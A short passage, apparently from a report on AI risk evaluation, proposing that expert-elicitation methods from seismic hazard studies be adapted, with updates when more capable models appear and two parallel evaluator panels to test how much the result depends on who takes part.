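The model of earthquake sources for the eastern United States took four years, and an AI study that slow would describe systems no longer in use. Participants in the 2026 workshop generally wanted updates when new evidence appeared, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on a fixed schedule. The evaluators would have to stay available after the final report to revisit one step without repeating the whole study.

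AI has a much larger pool of possible evaluators than ground motion, which has only a handful of leading specialists, so the sponsors could run two panels at once, with different integrators, and compare their answers. The Livermore and EPRI studies allowed a similar comparison in 1989, but they had questioned their experts in different ways, whereas these two panels would follow the same procedure. If the two panels' means were as far apart as the camps' medians, the result would depend mainly on who took part.
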